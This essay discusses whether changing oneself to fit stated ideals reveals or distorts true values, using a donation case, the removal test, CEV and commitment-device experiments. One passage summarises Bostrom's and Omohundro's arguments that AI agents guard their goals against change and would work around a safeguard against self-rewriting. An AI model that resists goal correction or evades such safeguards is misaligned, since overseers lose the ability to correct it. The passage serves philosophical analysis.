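# Whether changing oneself to fit one's stated ideals reveals or distorts one's true values

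## What is meant by a person's values, ideals and self-modification?

People often hold ideals that they do not live up to. Someone may believe in honesty, regular exercise or generosity to strangers, yet practise it much less than the belief would suggest. Philosophers have discussed this gap since Plato, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure it. It now also matters to designers of artificial intelligence (AI), since a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. People sometimes say that they would gladly change themselves to fit their ideals. Such a change might reveal what they valued all along, or it might replace it with something else.

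Suppose Ana earns $50,000 a year. She says she ought to give 20% of it ($10,000) to the poor, but she gives 2% ($1,000). A friend asks whether she would take a safe pill that made her give the full 20%, and she says yes. Ana also has an AI assistant that manages her accounts, and her only instruction to it is to serve her values. What should it do about the $9,000 she says she ought to give but doesn't? If it asked her, she would repeat that she ought to give 20%, as she has for years.

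### Terms for describing the case

Ana's 20% is an explicit ideal, meaning a standard or goal that a person states and endorses when asked, whether or not she acts on it. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, uses "ideals" in nearly this sense, for abstract goals that people embrace in words, usually with pride. The ideals people state can depend on how they are asked. In a psychological study that Hanson discusses, people first prompted to think abstractly were more willing to say that they would go out of their way to recycle a phone battery than people prompted to think concretely. People given no prompt answered like the second group. An ideal that Ana states in a reflective mood may therefore be grander than one she would state while paying bills.

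A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses, not from what she says. Economists, as Hanson remarks, tend to use "values" for whatever preferences explain behaviour, and Ana's bank statements seem to show a preference for keeping 98% of her income. Such inferences are uncertain because, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, many different sets of goals would make the same observed behaviour optimal, a difficulty known as degeneracy. Ana's record fits a woman who cares little about the poor, but also one who cares and forgets, one who fears losing her job, and one who thinks that charities waste money. Gabriel adds that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices that people actually face. Nobody has offered Ana a pill, so her "yes" is a statement about an imaginary choice, not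 a revealed preference.

People's choices can also differ from their stated values in matters that have little to do with morals. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI systems' answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People's relative priorities did not predict which concrete features they rated more highly, but did track the qualities they perceived in the answers. Similarly, Ana may sincerely value generosity and see a gift of 2% as generous.

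*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) offers some support for having an assistant simply go by the bank statements. In this experiment, one AI agent received 13 choices that a subject had made, and another received the subject's own written prompt. On average the choices conveyed the subject's preferences better, largely because subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. That reason doesn't apply to Ana, who can state her ideal to the percentage point.

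If Ana believes what she says, her conduct looks like akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the philosopher Donald Davidson's three conditions for it. The agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Ana clearly meets the first two conditions when she arranges her monthly gift, but whether she meets the third is open to dispute.

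In a 1952 book, before Davidson's 1970 paper, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare had in effect denied that anyone could meet all three. On his account, to judge that I ought to do something is to accept a command addressed to myself, and if I accept it sincerely, I carry it out if I can. So either Ana is psychologically unable to give 20%, or she does not fully judge that she ought to, and her "ought" only reports what respectable people would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that both happen but doubts that they cover every case. It cites J. L. Austin's example of a diner at High Table who takes two portions of ice cream against his principles, calmly and without losing control. Ana is much like him, since she sets up her small transfer just as calmly.

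Davidson argued that such people are logically possible. A judgement about what is best "all things considered" is relative to a body of reasons, and a person can hold it without also judging unconditionally that the thing is better. Davidson tied motivation to the unconditional judgement. If he is right, Ana's ideal can be a real judgement of hers even if it doesn't lead her to change her standing order.

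A cognitive bias, unlike akrasia, is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a standard of correct reasoning. That standard comes from logic, probability or the facts, so the error can be identified without knowing the person's ideals. For example, a shopper who thinks a coat is cheap because the shop has printed a higher price beside it is mistaken about the coat. The standard for akrasia is the agent's own verdict about what to do, so someone who never reached that verdict has not acted akratically. Whether Ana's 2% is relevantly like the shopper's error is one of the main points in dispute.

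Ana's answer about the pill expresses a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or act on. (Harry Frankfurt built a well-known theory of free will on this notion.) Her first-order desires are about money, holidays and poor families, while her second-order desire is about herself. A second-order desire is different from an ideal, and a person can have either without the other. Her brother might agree that people ought to give 20% but hate the idea of taking the pill. A man might wish he enjoyed opera because his friends do, without thinking that he ought to enjoy it.

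Self-modification is any deliberate change to one's own desires, habits or dispositions. Ana could sign a contract to forfeit $500 whenever she misses a donation, spend her evenings with people who give a lot in the hope of picking up the habit, or swallow the imaginary pill. The pill would change her fondness for the money, while the contract would only make it expensive to act on.

### Wanting, liking and approving

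When people talk about what someone "wants", they can mean at least three things. Wanting, in the narrow sense, is being moved to get or do something. Liking is enjoying it when it comes. Approving is endorsing it on reflection. These usually occur together, but a person can have one without the others. A man who opens the same news feed for the fifth time that day and gets no pleasure from it wants without liking. Someone can also like without wanting, as when a woman enjoys every swim she takes but can hardly ever get herself to the pool. A commenter on a blog post about human values describes approving on its own: he endorses helping sick friends but finds driving over with their groceries merely annoying.

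Laboratory evidence supports the split between wanting and liking. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the neuroscientists Robinson and Berridge (2024) review three decades of work on their own theory of addiction, in which the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting and has little to do with pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in certain reward regions never ate or pursued anything of their own accord, yet they made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more but show no more sign of liking it. In one human study, cocaine users could press a button for saline or a button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more often, even while insisting that both buttons gave a placebo and that they were trying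 them equally.

Approval can conflict with both. Robinson and Berridge describe urges to take a drug that persist for months or years after a person has stopped, often despite a sincere desire to quit and even when the person no longer expects to enjoy the drug much. These findings may not apply to Ana. "Wanting" in these experiments is a pull that particular cues trigger, much of the evidence comes from rats and drug users, and a salaried woman's attachment to her savings may work quite differently. But the experiments do show that being drawn to something doesn't prove that one enjoys it.

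Ana approves of giving 20% but wants to keep most of the money. She has not said whether she likes giving. The pill would make her want to give the amount she approves of giving, but she might well give $10,000 a year without enjoying it.

### Three senses of "true values"

Gabriel distinguishes six things that "value" can mean in discussions of what an AI should serve: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values in the moral sense. For Ana's purposes, these reduce to three things that someone might mean by her true values: what moves her, what she endorses, and what is good for her.

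If Ana's true values are what moves her, the assistant should probably leave the $9,000 alone. The obvious evidence of what moves her is her conduct, but one version of this idea relies on her feelings instead. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) locates a person's values in the yearning she feels when she imagines something, and distinguishes them from "Goodness", the messages about what one should value that she absorbed from parents, teachers and books. For Ana, the test would be whether she feels longing when she imagines a family lifted out of poverty, or mostly anxiety about not being a decent person. Only the longing would count towards her values, so even on this view the answer could be above 2%. One commenter replied that Wentworth was describing desires, and that "What do you value?" and "What are your values?" are different questions. That seems right about English, but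 it doesn't settle which question an assistant should ask.

There are also general reasons to look beyond what moves people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI with someone's values, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to bad circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as something people construct from their values, norms and reasons. On that view, an assistant should treat Ana's 2% as evidence about her values rather than as its target.

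In the second sense, where true values are what a person endorses, the assistant has a case for sending the whole $9,000, though not a conclusive one. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". This ties endorsement back to conduct, because someone would have to find choices that Ana made by her criterion. Many philosophers would also want to know what she would endorse under better conditions. Her figure might fall if she learned that her favourite charity squanders half its income, or that giving $10,000 a year would leave her unable to look after her mother. One such view is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

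What is good for Ana is a third matter, and neither her bank statements nor her stated ideals determine it. Gabriel lists health, security, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth among the goods that most accounts of well-being include. If Ana has no savings, the assistant should perhaps build up a reserve before it gives away anything more. If her failure to give is damaging her self-respect, a larger gift may do her good. But her ideal concerns the good of the poor rather than her own, and their need for the $9,000 counts here only through its effects on her. Gabriel himself stresses that even if something is in a person's interest, it does not follow that they ought to do it.

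### Three views of the change

Suppose the pill exists after all. Ana takes it, and a year later she has given $10,000 and has no regrets. What did she value the day before she took it?

On the revealing view, self-modification toward explicit ideals shows what the person valued all along. In Ana's case, this means she already valued giving at roughly the 20% level, but a persistent reluctance kept her from acting on that value until the pill removed it. Supporters of this view often rely on the removal test, the rule that a disposition is not part of a person's values if the person would choose to remove it.

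On the distorting view, such self-modification either replaces what the person valued or misrepresents it, and these are different objections. If the pill misrepresents Ana's values, the ideal was never really hers. She may profess it because her friends would think less of her otherwise. According to the essay *preference inversion*, the preferences people report are sometimes better understood as a political strategy and a response to coercion than as an honest account of what they want. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* explores a related possibility, in which an unconscious "master" holds a person's ultimate values and the values of the conscious "slave" merely serve them. Someone who accepted that picture would object that the pill puts the slave's values ahead of the master's.

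Someone can object that the pill replaced Ana's values and still accept that she meant every word. On this view, her attachments to her savings or her holidays were real values, and the pill destroyed them. When a reader asked Wentworth about future technology for altering minds, he compared it with heroin, which already allows people to overwrite their values. He answered that people typically want to avoid this given their current values, but once it has happened they have no particular reason to undo it. On that account, Ana's contentment a year later reflects only her new values.

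Both views assume that there was already a fact about what Ana valued. A third view, the creating view, is that the change makes a new value. The day before the pill, Ana had a figure that she professed, a record of small gifts, some feelings about each, and a "yes" to a hypothetical question. Perhaps these did not add up to any definite value placed on giving, whether at 2% or at 20%, and she settled the matter by taking the pill. *link thoughts on defining human preferences* suggests, as a tentative hypothesis, that work on AI safety may put too much weight on discovering our preferences and too little on creating them. If the creating view is right about Ana, her assistant could not work out what to do with the $9,000 even from complete knowledge of her as she was before the pill.

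## How does the argument from self-modification go?

The main argument for the revealing view starts from cognitive biases, which hardly anyone wants an assistant to respect. Suppose that Ana, like the shopper with the coat, thinks things are cheap whenever a shop prints a higher price beside them. Her assistant should ignore this habit and find her a good coat for little money, rather than conclude that she values high printed prices. According to the argument, the assistant should treat her small gifts the same way.

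### The four steps

1. A person's cognitive biases are no part of her values, because she would remove them if she could.
2. People would also remove the conduct in which they fall short of their explicit ideals.
3. We should treat like cases alike.
4. So that conduct is no part of their values either.

Ana is an example of step 2 because she said "yes" to the pill. If the argument works, the assistant has no more reason to give weight to her reluctance to part with the $9,000 than to her tendency to be swayed by printed prices.

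The argument depends mostly on the word "because" in step 1. Nearly everyone agrees that a person's biases aren't part of her values, but the argument also requires that this is because she is willing to remove them. Someone could hold instead that biases don't count simply because they are mistakes. Her willingness to lose her reluctance would then not show whether that reluctance is part of her values. How closely lapses resemble biases is a separate dispute. Step 2 is a prediction about what people would do, so evidence could refute it.

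Step 4 is also limited because it specifies only what the assistant should leave out. The assistant must still work out what remains, which includes Ana's ideal, her fondness for holidays and her worry about her mother's old age. Her reluctance to give may be nothing more than this fondness and worry, in which case there is no separate reluctance to leave out.

### The removal test as a formula

Steps 1 and 2 together apply the removal test, first to biases and then to lapses. Let P be a person, V(P) her values and d one of her dispositions. Let E be the evaluating standpoint, meaning the part, time or version of the person whose judgement decides whether a change is an improvement. The test is then:

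d ∉ V(P) if (P − d) ≻ᴱ (P + d)

In words, d is not part of P's values if, from standpoint E, the person without d ranks above the person with d. The formula compares the two versions of the person and leaves out any difficulty or risk in changing from one to the other. Ana might refuse a real pill because she distrusted the manufacturer, and her refusal would not be evidence about her values.

The result can depend entirely on E, and the formula doesn't specify which version of Ana E should be. On a Sunday evening, after reading about a famine, Ana would rather not have the reluctance, so the formula removes it. On the day her car needs a new gearbox, she may feel that she would be better off without the nagging idea that she owes strangers $10,000 a year. If we take that idea as d and Ana at the garage as E, the same formula removes her ideal.

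Philosophical definitions of value can have the same gap. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) defines a value, roughly, as whatever we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. He then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. In the removal test, both are questions about E.

A more technical problem is that the formula tests dispositions one at a time. Suppose a man frets about money and also keeps a rigid budget, and either habit is enough to keep him out of debt. He would gladly lose either one if he kept the other, so the formula excludes both, even though he would never choose to lose both. A supporter can fix this by having E rank whole versions of the person and then checking which dispositions the best version lacks. But which version of herself is best is a much harder question for Ana than whether she would take a pill, and she has probably never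 thought about it.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the argument already appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004). In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Besides correcting for missing information, he counts a person's wish to be better, since everyone has parts of themselves that they would change if they could.

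Yudkowsky gives a darker example than Ana's, in which Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. Suppose we could look inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He suspects that if self-modification were routine, we would see Fred's regret after changing himself as analogous to his regret on learning that the diamond was in box B. This argument is very close to steps 1 and 3, except that it uses hatred instead of a lapse and a factual mistake instead of a bias.

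Yudkowsky has much more evidence about Fred than Ana's assistant has about Ana. Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he gave up the myth that inspired it, and his stated reason for the killing is a rationalisation. Ana has only answered one hypothetical question. Yudkowsky also wants an AI to be slower to act on a distant extrapolation than to hold back because of one. Under that rule, an AI should be slower to send off Ana's $9,000 than to leave out Fred's wish to kill, since leaving out the wish only means holding back. Before finishing the essay, though, Yudkowsky came to doubt whether the rule belonged in the basic design.

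CEV concerns what humankind as a whole would want, where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it was designed for a machine far more capable than any person, not for a household assistant. Yudkowsky recommends that human helpers stop extrapolating a friend's wishes at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helper should accept his decision.

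Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, replaces the wish to be a better person with the condition that we "had better self-control or self-modification ability". The page notes in passing that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. This is the question of what to put in for E, and the page leaves it open. In one example, which favours ideals over appetites, it would be unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni pizza on the grounds that they would enjoy it most. But the vegetarians are presumably acting on their ideal already, so the example doesn't apply to someone like Ana.

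The argument also answers a practical worry about machines that learn what people want by watching them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that researchers who build such systems often assume people roughly maximise expected utility, which means they choose whatever has the best average outcome by their own standards. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an institute for AI ethics in Munich, likewise describes alignment methods as working from revealed preferences. A system that treats choices this way would infer that someone who wasted an afternoon preferred to waste it.

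A commenter on an online rationality forum had drafted a specification for an AI that would infer everyone's preferences and serve a weighted average of them. He wrote that if the AI counted his akrasia among his preferences, "I'm screwed". He admitted that as long as nobody has a cure for akrasia, his talk of worthwhile projects might be empty words about things that sound nice. But he would certainly want a cure if there were one, and his suggestion that this might be the preference that mattered is the simplest form of the removal test.

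The person he was arguing with preferred to think of people as having several sets of preferences, each of which would grow stronger if the others were weakened. Losing his akrasia would help his love of truth, but losing his guilt and sense of responsibility would equally help his urge to procrastinate, as in the case of Ana at the garage. The commenter with the specification replied that the sets must be combined somehow, since a person will in the end prefer one action over another. But combining them only predicts what the person will do, and doesn't settle which set may remove the others.

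The theory of goal-directed agents gives the argument some support. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. It usually also has a reason to improve its reasoning, since better reasoning leads to decisions that serve its goals. More generally, an agent with a goal has reason to change anything in itself that hinders its pursuit of that goal.

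Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an example in a conference talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). Suppose engineers try to stop a machine from rewriting itself by making it feel nauseous whenever it considers doing so. Omohundro thinks the machine would look for a way around the nausea, perhaps by building other programs to do the work for it. If Ana's goal is to give away 20%, her reluctance is like the nausea, and she has good reason to get around it.

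We can use the theory to predict what an agent will do about obstacles only once we know its goals. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions, so an agent with almost any goal would want to correct its false predictions. But an agent that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to correct that want, because the want leads to the cheesecakes. Keeping her savings may also be one of Ana's goals, and her ideal gets in its way. We are still trying to find out which of her dispositions are goals and which are obstacles.

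### Alexander's buttons

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended the view, which Hanson disputes, that a person's conscious goals deserve a respect that unconscious urges don't. He used imaginary buttons to separate real preferences from mere urges. Suppose Alexander is on a diet and feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. He would feel no urge to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the shop into his stomach, and he would happily press a green button that removed the urge. If someone took the cookie away and he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset when he remembered.

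Little Timmy wants to be an astronaut. He would press a button that made him one, and he would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he would never become one. If someone distracted him until he missed the deadline to apply to astronaut school, he would be angry. Alexander concludes that Timmy has something like a real preference, while the urge for the cookie depends too much on its setting to count as one.

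Only the green button is the removal test. The other two test whether a person would accept the thing by some new route and whether he minds missing it. The three tests agree about the cookie and the astronaut, but not about Ana. She says she would press a button that removed her attachment to her money. But she would also gladly press one that added $9,000 to her account, and if a clerical error sent $9,000 of hers to a charity, she would probably ring the bank. In those two respects, her attachment resembles Timmy's wish. Her ideal resembles it less, because Timmy would press a button that made him an astronaut, while Ana hasn't sent another $9,000 to the poor even though she could do so on her bank's website.

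Alexander was aware of people like her. He admitted that conscious preferences often seem "divorced from the reality of daily life", and gave the example of someone who thinks helping others matters most but donates much less than half of his income.

One of Alexander's readers objected that a heroin user doesn't just take whatever heroin is in front of him but invents new ways of getting it, which looks like pursuing a goal. Another replied that he would press a button to remove a craving for heroin and consider the problem solved, but would never press one to remove his wish for peace on earth. So the removal test can still distinguish a craving from a goal, even when people pursue both inventively. A respondent, apparently Alexander himself, conceded that his model was too simple.

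A different reader hated procrastinating but avoided anti-procrastination methods "out of fear they might actually work". The thread's explanation was that part of a procrastinator wants to waste time on the internet and so avoids anything that would stop it. These methods are about as close to a green button as real life offers, and the reader wouldn't press it. The test removes the procrastination if E is the part that hates it, but keeps it if E is the part that avoids the methods. This seems to me the most damaging reply to Alexander's version, since he imagined someone who would press the button without hesitation.

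Another reader pointed out that a person can want a desire at one time and not at another. He wanted to be rid of his urge to browse a website about television when he had to prepare for a job interview, but was glad of it when he needed to unwind afterwards. Whether he would remove the urge depends on whether d is defined as "browsing" or "browsing before interviews". Similarly, Ana might want to lose her reluctance to give away money she would otherwise waste, but keep her reluctance to give away money her mother may need.

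### The fear of water

A separate discussion on the same forum applied the argument to altruism. One participant couldn't see why anybody would want to act more altruistic than they really were. It sounded to him like going against one's actual values in favour of fictional ones. A defender of the idea asked him to imagine that a child is drowning in your neighbour's pool, and you could save the child at no risk, but you are afraid of water. If you care to some extent about other people's suffering, it makes sense to wish you weren't afraid, even if you have no interest in swimming and the fear never bothers you otherwise. In the same way, he argued, it can make sense to wish you were less selfish than you are.

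The sceptic agreed about the fear, as long as it reflected none of his values, but he didn't accept that selfishness was similar. He said that a person either is that selfish or isn't. In effect, the defender was telling him that anyone with "even an inkling of altruism" should turn it into a core value that overrides everything else.

The defender replied, "Well, of course you should". He explained that his "should" assumed his own, roughly utilitarian morality, by which a person ought to do as much for human well-being as possible. That may be good moral advice, but it bases the removal test on the defender's moral theory instead of on what the sceptic would judge at any time or in any mood. By that method we could prove that anyone secretly values whatever we think they ought to value.

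The defender gave a better answer elsewhere in the exchange. He had said that the fear gets in the way of preferences that you "much more strongly prefer to hold", and an inkling doesn't meet that condition. He also allowed that a man could consistently say that his altruism was limited, that he was happy with the limit, and that he would refuse a pill to raise it. So the argument applies only to people who already rank their altruism above the things that compete with it, and Ana's "yes" is some evidence that she is one of them.

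Even for them, the story does not prove all of step 4. The defender said outright that the fear was a preference, but argued that a person can sensibly favour some of her preferences over others. Someone who held the distorting view could accept all of that and add that the less favoured preference was still one of her values until she got rid of it. The fear of water is also unusually easy to give up, because in the story it brings nothing anyone would miss, whereas Ana's $9,000 a year pays for things she enjoys.

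### Removal for the wrong kind of reason

Some dispositions that people would remove are plainly part of what they value. Suppose a widow would take a pill to end her grief because it hurts and keeps her awake. The removal test then excludes her grief from her values. An assistant that followed the test might clear away her husband's photographs and cancel her visits to his grave, since only the grief made her want them. She would be appalled, because she grieves out of love for him.

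Suppose someone offers a violinist $1 million to take a pill that will end her love of music. Her daughter needs an expensive operation, so she accepts. The removal test implies that her love of music was never one of her values. But she gave up something she valued for something she valued more, as people do when they sell the family home.

Bostrom describes similar cases for artificial agents. Such an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals, but he lists several reasons it might have to change one. It might want to make a good impression on possible partners, or to satisfy others who care what its goals are. It might also drop a goal to save storage space, if the goal would hardly ever make a difference. None of these reasons implies that the old goal was a mistake. Philosophers call a reason for having or losing an attitude the wrong kind of reason when it has no bearing on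 whether the attitude fits its object.

The natural repair is to restrict the reasons that count. On this test, d is no part of P's values only if E prefers the person without d because E judges that d gives its object the wrong weight. The pain of having d, a payment for losing it and the impression it makes on other people don't count as reasons. The widow doesn't think she is making too much of her husband's death, so her grief remains part of her values. The violinist's love of music does too, because she still thinks music deserves it. The dieter does think his urge gives the cookie too much weight, and Ana, as a shopper, would admit that she gives too much weight to the printed price. So the test still excludes both the urge and the attention to price, as the argument requires.

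The assistant now also needs to know why Ana said yes to the pill. If she thinks that 2% gives the poor too little weight beside her own comfort, the assistant can disregard her reluctance, but if she is only tired of feeling guilty, her reluctance still counts. The assistant could find out by offering her a second pill that takes away the guilt and leaves her giving 2%. If she would be just as happy with that one, her "yes" had little to do with the poor.

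Some answers would remain hard to classify. Bostrom mentions that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Ana may want above all to be generous, and be unmoved by the news that a stranger has given the $9,000 instead. Her reason would then concern the kind of person she is as much as what the poor deserve, and I doubt that the restricted test can classify it clearly.

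The repair also makes the test depend on Ana's opinions. The original test seemed to infer her values from what she would choose to do to herself, but the restricted test relies on her judgement that she gives too little, which is nearly the same as her explicit ideal. Someone who suspected that the ideal was never really hers would have no more reason to trust the judgement.

Another question from Yudkowsky's essay might replace the removal test. Before working out Fred's volition, an AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in it. The widow could wish for her grief to end and still want her love for her husband to count in everything the AI did for her. (A millionaire could pay someone to answer this question falsely too, so it needs the same restriction on reasons.) Ana could take the pill tomorrow and still want the assistant to leave her savings alone tonight, so the question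 separates a wish to change from a wish for the assistant to treat her as though she had already changed.

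## Would people in fact change themselves to fit their ideals?

The second step of the argument is a prediction that people would remove conduct that falls short of their ideals. Ana's hypothetical "yes" to the pill is only weak evidence for it. Economists have run more demanding tests with commitment devices, which make it difficult or expensive for people to do later what they now think they shouldn't. Odysseus used one when he had his crew tie him to the mast so he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

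Such a device doesn't change the disposition itself, but accepting one is at least an action, and if someone refuses one that would be easy to use, we have some reason to doubt that she wanted to change.

### Savings, cigarettes and phones

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank's marketers then visited 710 of them, chosen at random, to offer a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Each client picked a date or a target sum and could withdraw nothing until she reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened one.

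Clients didn't have to use the account once they had opened it, and a year later about half of the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos ($2). By then 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had matured, and the holders of all but one left the money in, so clients who reached their goals seemed content with the lock.

On average, clients who received the offer added 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings at the bank than a control group did, or about 80% of what they had started with. That estimate is imprecise and not statistically distinguishable from the average gain among clients whom marketers had only urged to save. There is clearer evidence that the offer made clients' savings more likely to grow at all.

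It is also unclear whether clients wanted the lock to protect their savings from themselves or from other people. The survey had asked them to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums six and seven months away. Women who were impatient only about the nearer choice were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, as we would expect if they wanted protection from their own impatience. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues also discuss the possibility that some women wanted to keep their savings from their families, which would not be an attempt to change themselves.

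Smoking is a cleaner test in that respect. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract at the same bank for people who wanted to quit. A smoker paid money into an account without interest for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got everything back. If he failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave the money to charity. Marketers approached smokers in the street and offered the contract to 781 of them. Only 83 (11%) signed, although 72.5% had just said they wanted to stop smoking at some time in their lives.

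Most of them may have meant some distant year, but about 18% said they wanted to stop now, and the figures for signers and refusers imply that fewer than one in five of this group signed. Convenience also made a difference. About 12% signed when the bank would send someone each week to collect deposits, compared with about 4% when they had to take the money to a branch themselves.

By the end of the six months, the average signer had staked 553 pesos ($11), or roughly what he would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Two-thirds of the signers failed and lost their money. Still, the contract seems to have helped. After a year, when nobody had any money at stake, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts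 people who missed the test. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board, as both disclosed.)

*When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which low-income people chose their own instalment plans and the penalties for breaking them. Average savings at the bank rose a good deal, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low. People can evidently want to be held to a plan and still choose terms that don't make them keep to it.

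Far more people accepted a tool that was free and already on their phones. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020 and analysed the 1,933 who finished the study. Everyone installed an app that recorded screen time, and a random group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Most users who hit a limit could "snooze" it for extra time, in some versions after a wait of up to 20 minutes.

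In the opening survey, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in limits, and 42% thought they used their phones the right amount. Yet about 89% of the group with access to limits set them tighter than their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Their time on six tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube, fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The limits were tight enough to cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier phone use, and the actual drop was smaller mainly because people kept pressing snooze.

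The survey probably accounts for part of the jump from 23% to 89%. It asked participants what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits immediately. Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. A person may sincerely want to use her phone less but never open the settings menu until somebody walks her through it.

Another part of the experiment came closer to changing people's dispositions. Some participants were paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less. The payments had apparently weakened the habit, though the effect was fading. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by Allcott,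 Gentzkow and Song based on the same experiment, attributes about a third of social media use to addiction, defined as a combination of habit and poor self-control.

### Gym contracts in both directions

People may also accept a commitment device for reasons unrelated to wanting to change. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if she went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can't earn her more money, so she should want it only for the extra push. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

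The researchers then offered members the same $80 on condition that they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts. Nobody can sensibly want to be pushed to go both at least 12 times and fewer than 12 times in the same month. But members who took a contract to go more were more likely to take the opposite one, and about half of them took both, according to the abstract of a later version of the paper. Members who expected to go far too often to fulfil a "fewer visits" contract were almost as likely to accept it as the others, so members weren't just taking contracts they expected to fulfil anyway.

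Carrera and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some members misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, and some feel pressure to say yes or like agreeing to offers. Even random mistakes would inflate the apparent demand for a contract that few people want. Suppose only 5% of members truly want one, and one member in ten picks the wrong option by accident. Of every 1,000 members, 45 of the 50 who want the contract will take it, but so will 95 of the 950 who don't. The observed rate would be 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

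The researchers also reminded some members how often they had been to the gym and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This reduced demand for the contracts to go more often. That fits the idea that members had signed because they overestimated their chances, since someone who expects to miss the target also expects to lose the $80. The researchers estimated that the contracts left people who took them worse off by an average of about $8, $19 and $11 for the three targets, even after counting the benefits of the extra exercise.

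None of this means that the members were happy with how often they went. Carrera and colleagues also measured their wish to change in a way that random mistakes should distort much less. They asked each member how often she would go if each visit earned her a given payment, and how much she would pay for that arrangement. From the answers they calculated a "behaviour change premium":

premium = [w(p + Δ) − w(p)] / Δ − [a(p + Δ) + a(p)] / 2

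Suppose a member expects to make eight visits at the current payment per visit and nine if the payment rose by a dollar. If she cared only about the money, the increase would be worth about $8.50 to her. If she would pay $10.50 for it, she must value the ninth visit at $2 beyond the money. On average, members valued each additional visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 beyond the money, so they did want to change, at least a little. But members who valued additional visits more were no more likely to sign a contract.

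Allcott and colleagues reply to this criticism that their participants set and kept limits over 12 weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once, and that those who used the limits also tended to show on other measures that they wanted to cut down. This seems convincing for the phone experiment, but less so for the savings and smoking studies, where a marketer made the offer face to face and the pressure to agree was probably stronger. Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts, and only 17 mentioned confusion, pressure or similar explanations.

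### What refusals show

The economist Bryan Caplan draws the opposite lesson from people who don't sign up. He believes that much talk of self-control problems is just what people are supposed to say, and he points out that stickK, the website Karlan ran, has attracted little interest. If people badly wanted to change, we might expect them to welcome a service that would hold them to it.

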